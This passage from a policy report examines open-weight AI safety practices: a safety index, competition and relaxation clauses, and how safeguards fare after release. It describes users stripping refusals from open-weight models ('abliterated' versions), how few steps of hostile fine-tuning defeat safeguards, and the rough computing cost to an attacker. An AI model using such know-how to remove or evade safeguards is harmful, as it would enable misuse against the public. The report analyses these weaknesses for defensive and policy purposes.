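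The index has other limits. It relies mostly on what companies publish, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly. Z.ai was one of five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June, before either of Z.ai's releases. It also leaves out Moonshot and the small firms that adapt and host other people's models.

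### What helps practices spread

Published safety methods spread quickly, but developers don't necessarily act on them. By July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, was building on work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR. It analysed each risk by where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what capability they would need. This gave Chinese developers a worked example from their own country. Almost a year later, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a framework, so a lack of know-how was evidently not what held them back.

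Shared tools spread differently, because a company can provide them without following the practices they support. Mistral, which scored last in the index in July 2026, also released Shieldstral, the small open-weight classifier that screens text and images. Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size. Around the same time, the networking company Cisco released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for flaws in code. These tools reduce the cost of safety for a startup or hosting company that wants it. They also shift the safety work from the developer to the customer, who may choose not to do it.

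Customers encourage some safeguards and discourage others. They want agents that outsiders can't hijack, which may be why GLM-5.2 did well in that test, but they dislike refusals. After its break-in, Hugging Face needed a model that would read real attack commands, and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) put a commercial model's refusal in the headline. That was good publicity for a model with few limits. Market demand will probably spread safeguards that protect customers much faster than those that protect everyone else.

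Laws are better at getting companies to publish safety documents than at changing what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute observed that the five American companies, including xAI, published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute's reviewers credited xAI with some useful analysis of threats, but found that nobody at the company had clear authority to act on the thresholds, which made them "effectively non-binding". It was also the first time since the index began that xAI did not answer the institute's survey. A legal duty to publish a framework seems to have given outsiders something to criticise, which has some value, but it does not seem to have made xAI's practices good.

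For Chinese developers, law may matter more than any other influence. The reviewers thought Z.ai's score mostly reflected the rules it operates under, and one called its reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". A company like that would presumably change its releases quickly if the government told it to. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought such a change might be close, because GLM-5.2 had come so near to the leading models. China's leadership has supported open weights, so new rules might aim to shape releases without ending them.

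Staff who change employers may also bring practices with them. This is hard to test, because companies rarely say which employee introduced a practice or where that person learned it.

A common standard for releases would do more than any of these influences to make developers comparable. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered standard that requires developers to provide more evidence of safety for more capable models. The most capable models might be available only to verified users. Such a standard would have required Z.ai to show what its two weeks of testing found. If DeepSeek's and Alibaba's 2025 models had reached a tier that required evidence, the companies could not have released them on assurances alone.

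### What wears them away

Cost is a weaker explanation for missing safety work than it seems. A large laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, or about 1.8% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. That is a serious expense for Z.ai but a trivial one for Google or Meta, yet none of the nine companies had run such a trial for the model the index assessed. Other practices cost very little, such as publishing a whistleblower protection policy, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had done so. Fixed costs don't explain why companies worth tens of billions of dollars skip the cheap steps, though they may well explain why a startup with 20 employees has no safeguards team.

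Competition explains more. The US government's order against Fable 5 came on 12 June, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day, a Saturday. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thought Z.ai was taking advantage of anger at Anthropic for placing hidden safeguards on some work by AI researchers. If Lambert is right, an established developer's strictness helped a newer one sell a less restricted model.

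Long delays also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights and launched GLM-5.3 only 59 days later. A two-week delay would take up about a quarter of that interval. If Z.ai had waited the 90 days that software maintainers usually get, it could have had a newer model ready before it published the old one. The pace of releases therefore limits how far an open-weight developer can copy staged release, even if it wants to.

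The established developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made some commitment to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold, but all four have since weakened or dropped it. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own, but now commits only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The reviewers concluded that these changes encourage a race to the bottom, and one thought that Anthropic's change had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

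One reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may lose customers and influence to less careful ones, and the world may be no safer. The strength of that argument depends on what attackers do when a careful company blocks them. In the invented example from the beginning, 1,000 attackers start with a closed model, and each has a 5% chance of success if nothing stops them. The developer can keep strict safeguards that stop 90% of the attackers, or switch to looser ones that stop only 50%.

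| What blocked attackers do | Successes with strict safeguards | Successes with relaxed safeguards | Successes that strictness prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Switch to an open-weight model with a 3% chance of success | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Switch to an open-weight model with a 5% chance of success | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, 5 of the 100 attackers who get past the strict safeguards succeed, as do 27 of the 900 who switch. Strict safeguards are pointless only in the last row, where every blocked attacker switches and the open-weight model is just as good. In the other rows, a rival's carelessness is a poor reason for a developer to relax its own safeguards. Known attacks don't resemble the last row, since few attackers are known to have switched and the best closed models are still better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

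The clauses could also reinforce each other. An entrant with no framework could publish a capable model, an incumbent could cite that model when relaxing its own rules, and the next entrant would then have a lower standard to copy. The index documents clauses that would allow this, but doesn't show that a company has used one. Anthropic's conduct in June points the other way. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed, which gave Anthropic a good excuse to do nothing. The company trained a stricter classifier anyway, though under heavy government pressure.

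### Safeguards that survive release

An open-weight developer could avoid much of this problem by building safeguards into the weights that users can't remove, if that were possible. Users can remove refusals, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the open-weight models it covered had little resistance to misuse anyway. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused only occasionally.

Users don't need to remove the refusals themselves. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper reports finding about 7,000 models by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated". In an abliterated model, somebody has removed the internal pattern that produces refusals. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

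Removing safeguards makes more difference in larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much additional dangerous knowledge and skill a model displays after they remove its safeguards. They tested two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap grew with size, both in hacking and on biological and chemical questions. A good refusal score is therefore most misleading for the most capable models, whose safeguards conceal more dangerous ability. This is why Casper wants developers to test an altered version before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

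Researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards resist tampering, but have made little progress. According to Casper, the best methods that developers apply after the main training withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can involve thousands of steps.

Filtering the training data works better. If the developer removes most text about biological threats before training, the model contains much less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to uncover. A study by Casper, EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that this made models about ten times as resistant to tampering as the earlier methods did. But the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI removed about half of some biology data before training gpt-oss, which made little difference.

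Filtering lasts ten times as long as the older methods, which is a big improvement, but the older methods don't last long. Suppose they last for 200 training steps and filtering lasts for 2,000, and each step takes ten seconds on a machine rented for $24 an hour. The attacker's computing cost would rise from about $13 to about $133. These figures are assumptions for a fairly small model, but they suggest that computing cost would not be the main barrier. The attacker would also have to find suitable biology texts and know which ones to trust, which would be harder for a novice than paying for the computing. A skilled group could do it and then publish the result for everyone else.

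Filtering has other weaknesses. Casper calls the study a proof of concept and says that curating data accurately at full scale is very difficult. A filter can leave in too much dangerous material, or remove so much that the model gets worse at ordinary medicine and biology. A filtered model may also be able to use the missing research if a user gives it the papers or connects it to a search engine.

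Another approach is to publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on the developer's computers. Nobody could then run the whole model without contacting the developer, which could monitor use and cut people off. Casper lists the security and efficiency of such split models as open problems. Split models would also lose much of what attracts people to open weights. Hugging Face, for example, could not have kept its stolen passwords entirely in-house if its model had to send data to Z.ai.

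Filtering training data looks much less promising for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out virology and still sell a good programming assistant, but much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it. Much of GLM-5.3's skill also came from practice tasks that rewarded it for finding flaws, and removing documents from the original training data would not undo that training. Leaving out those tasks would make the model less useful to defenders, and anyone with the weights, enough computing power and similar tasks could train the skill back in.
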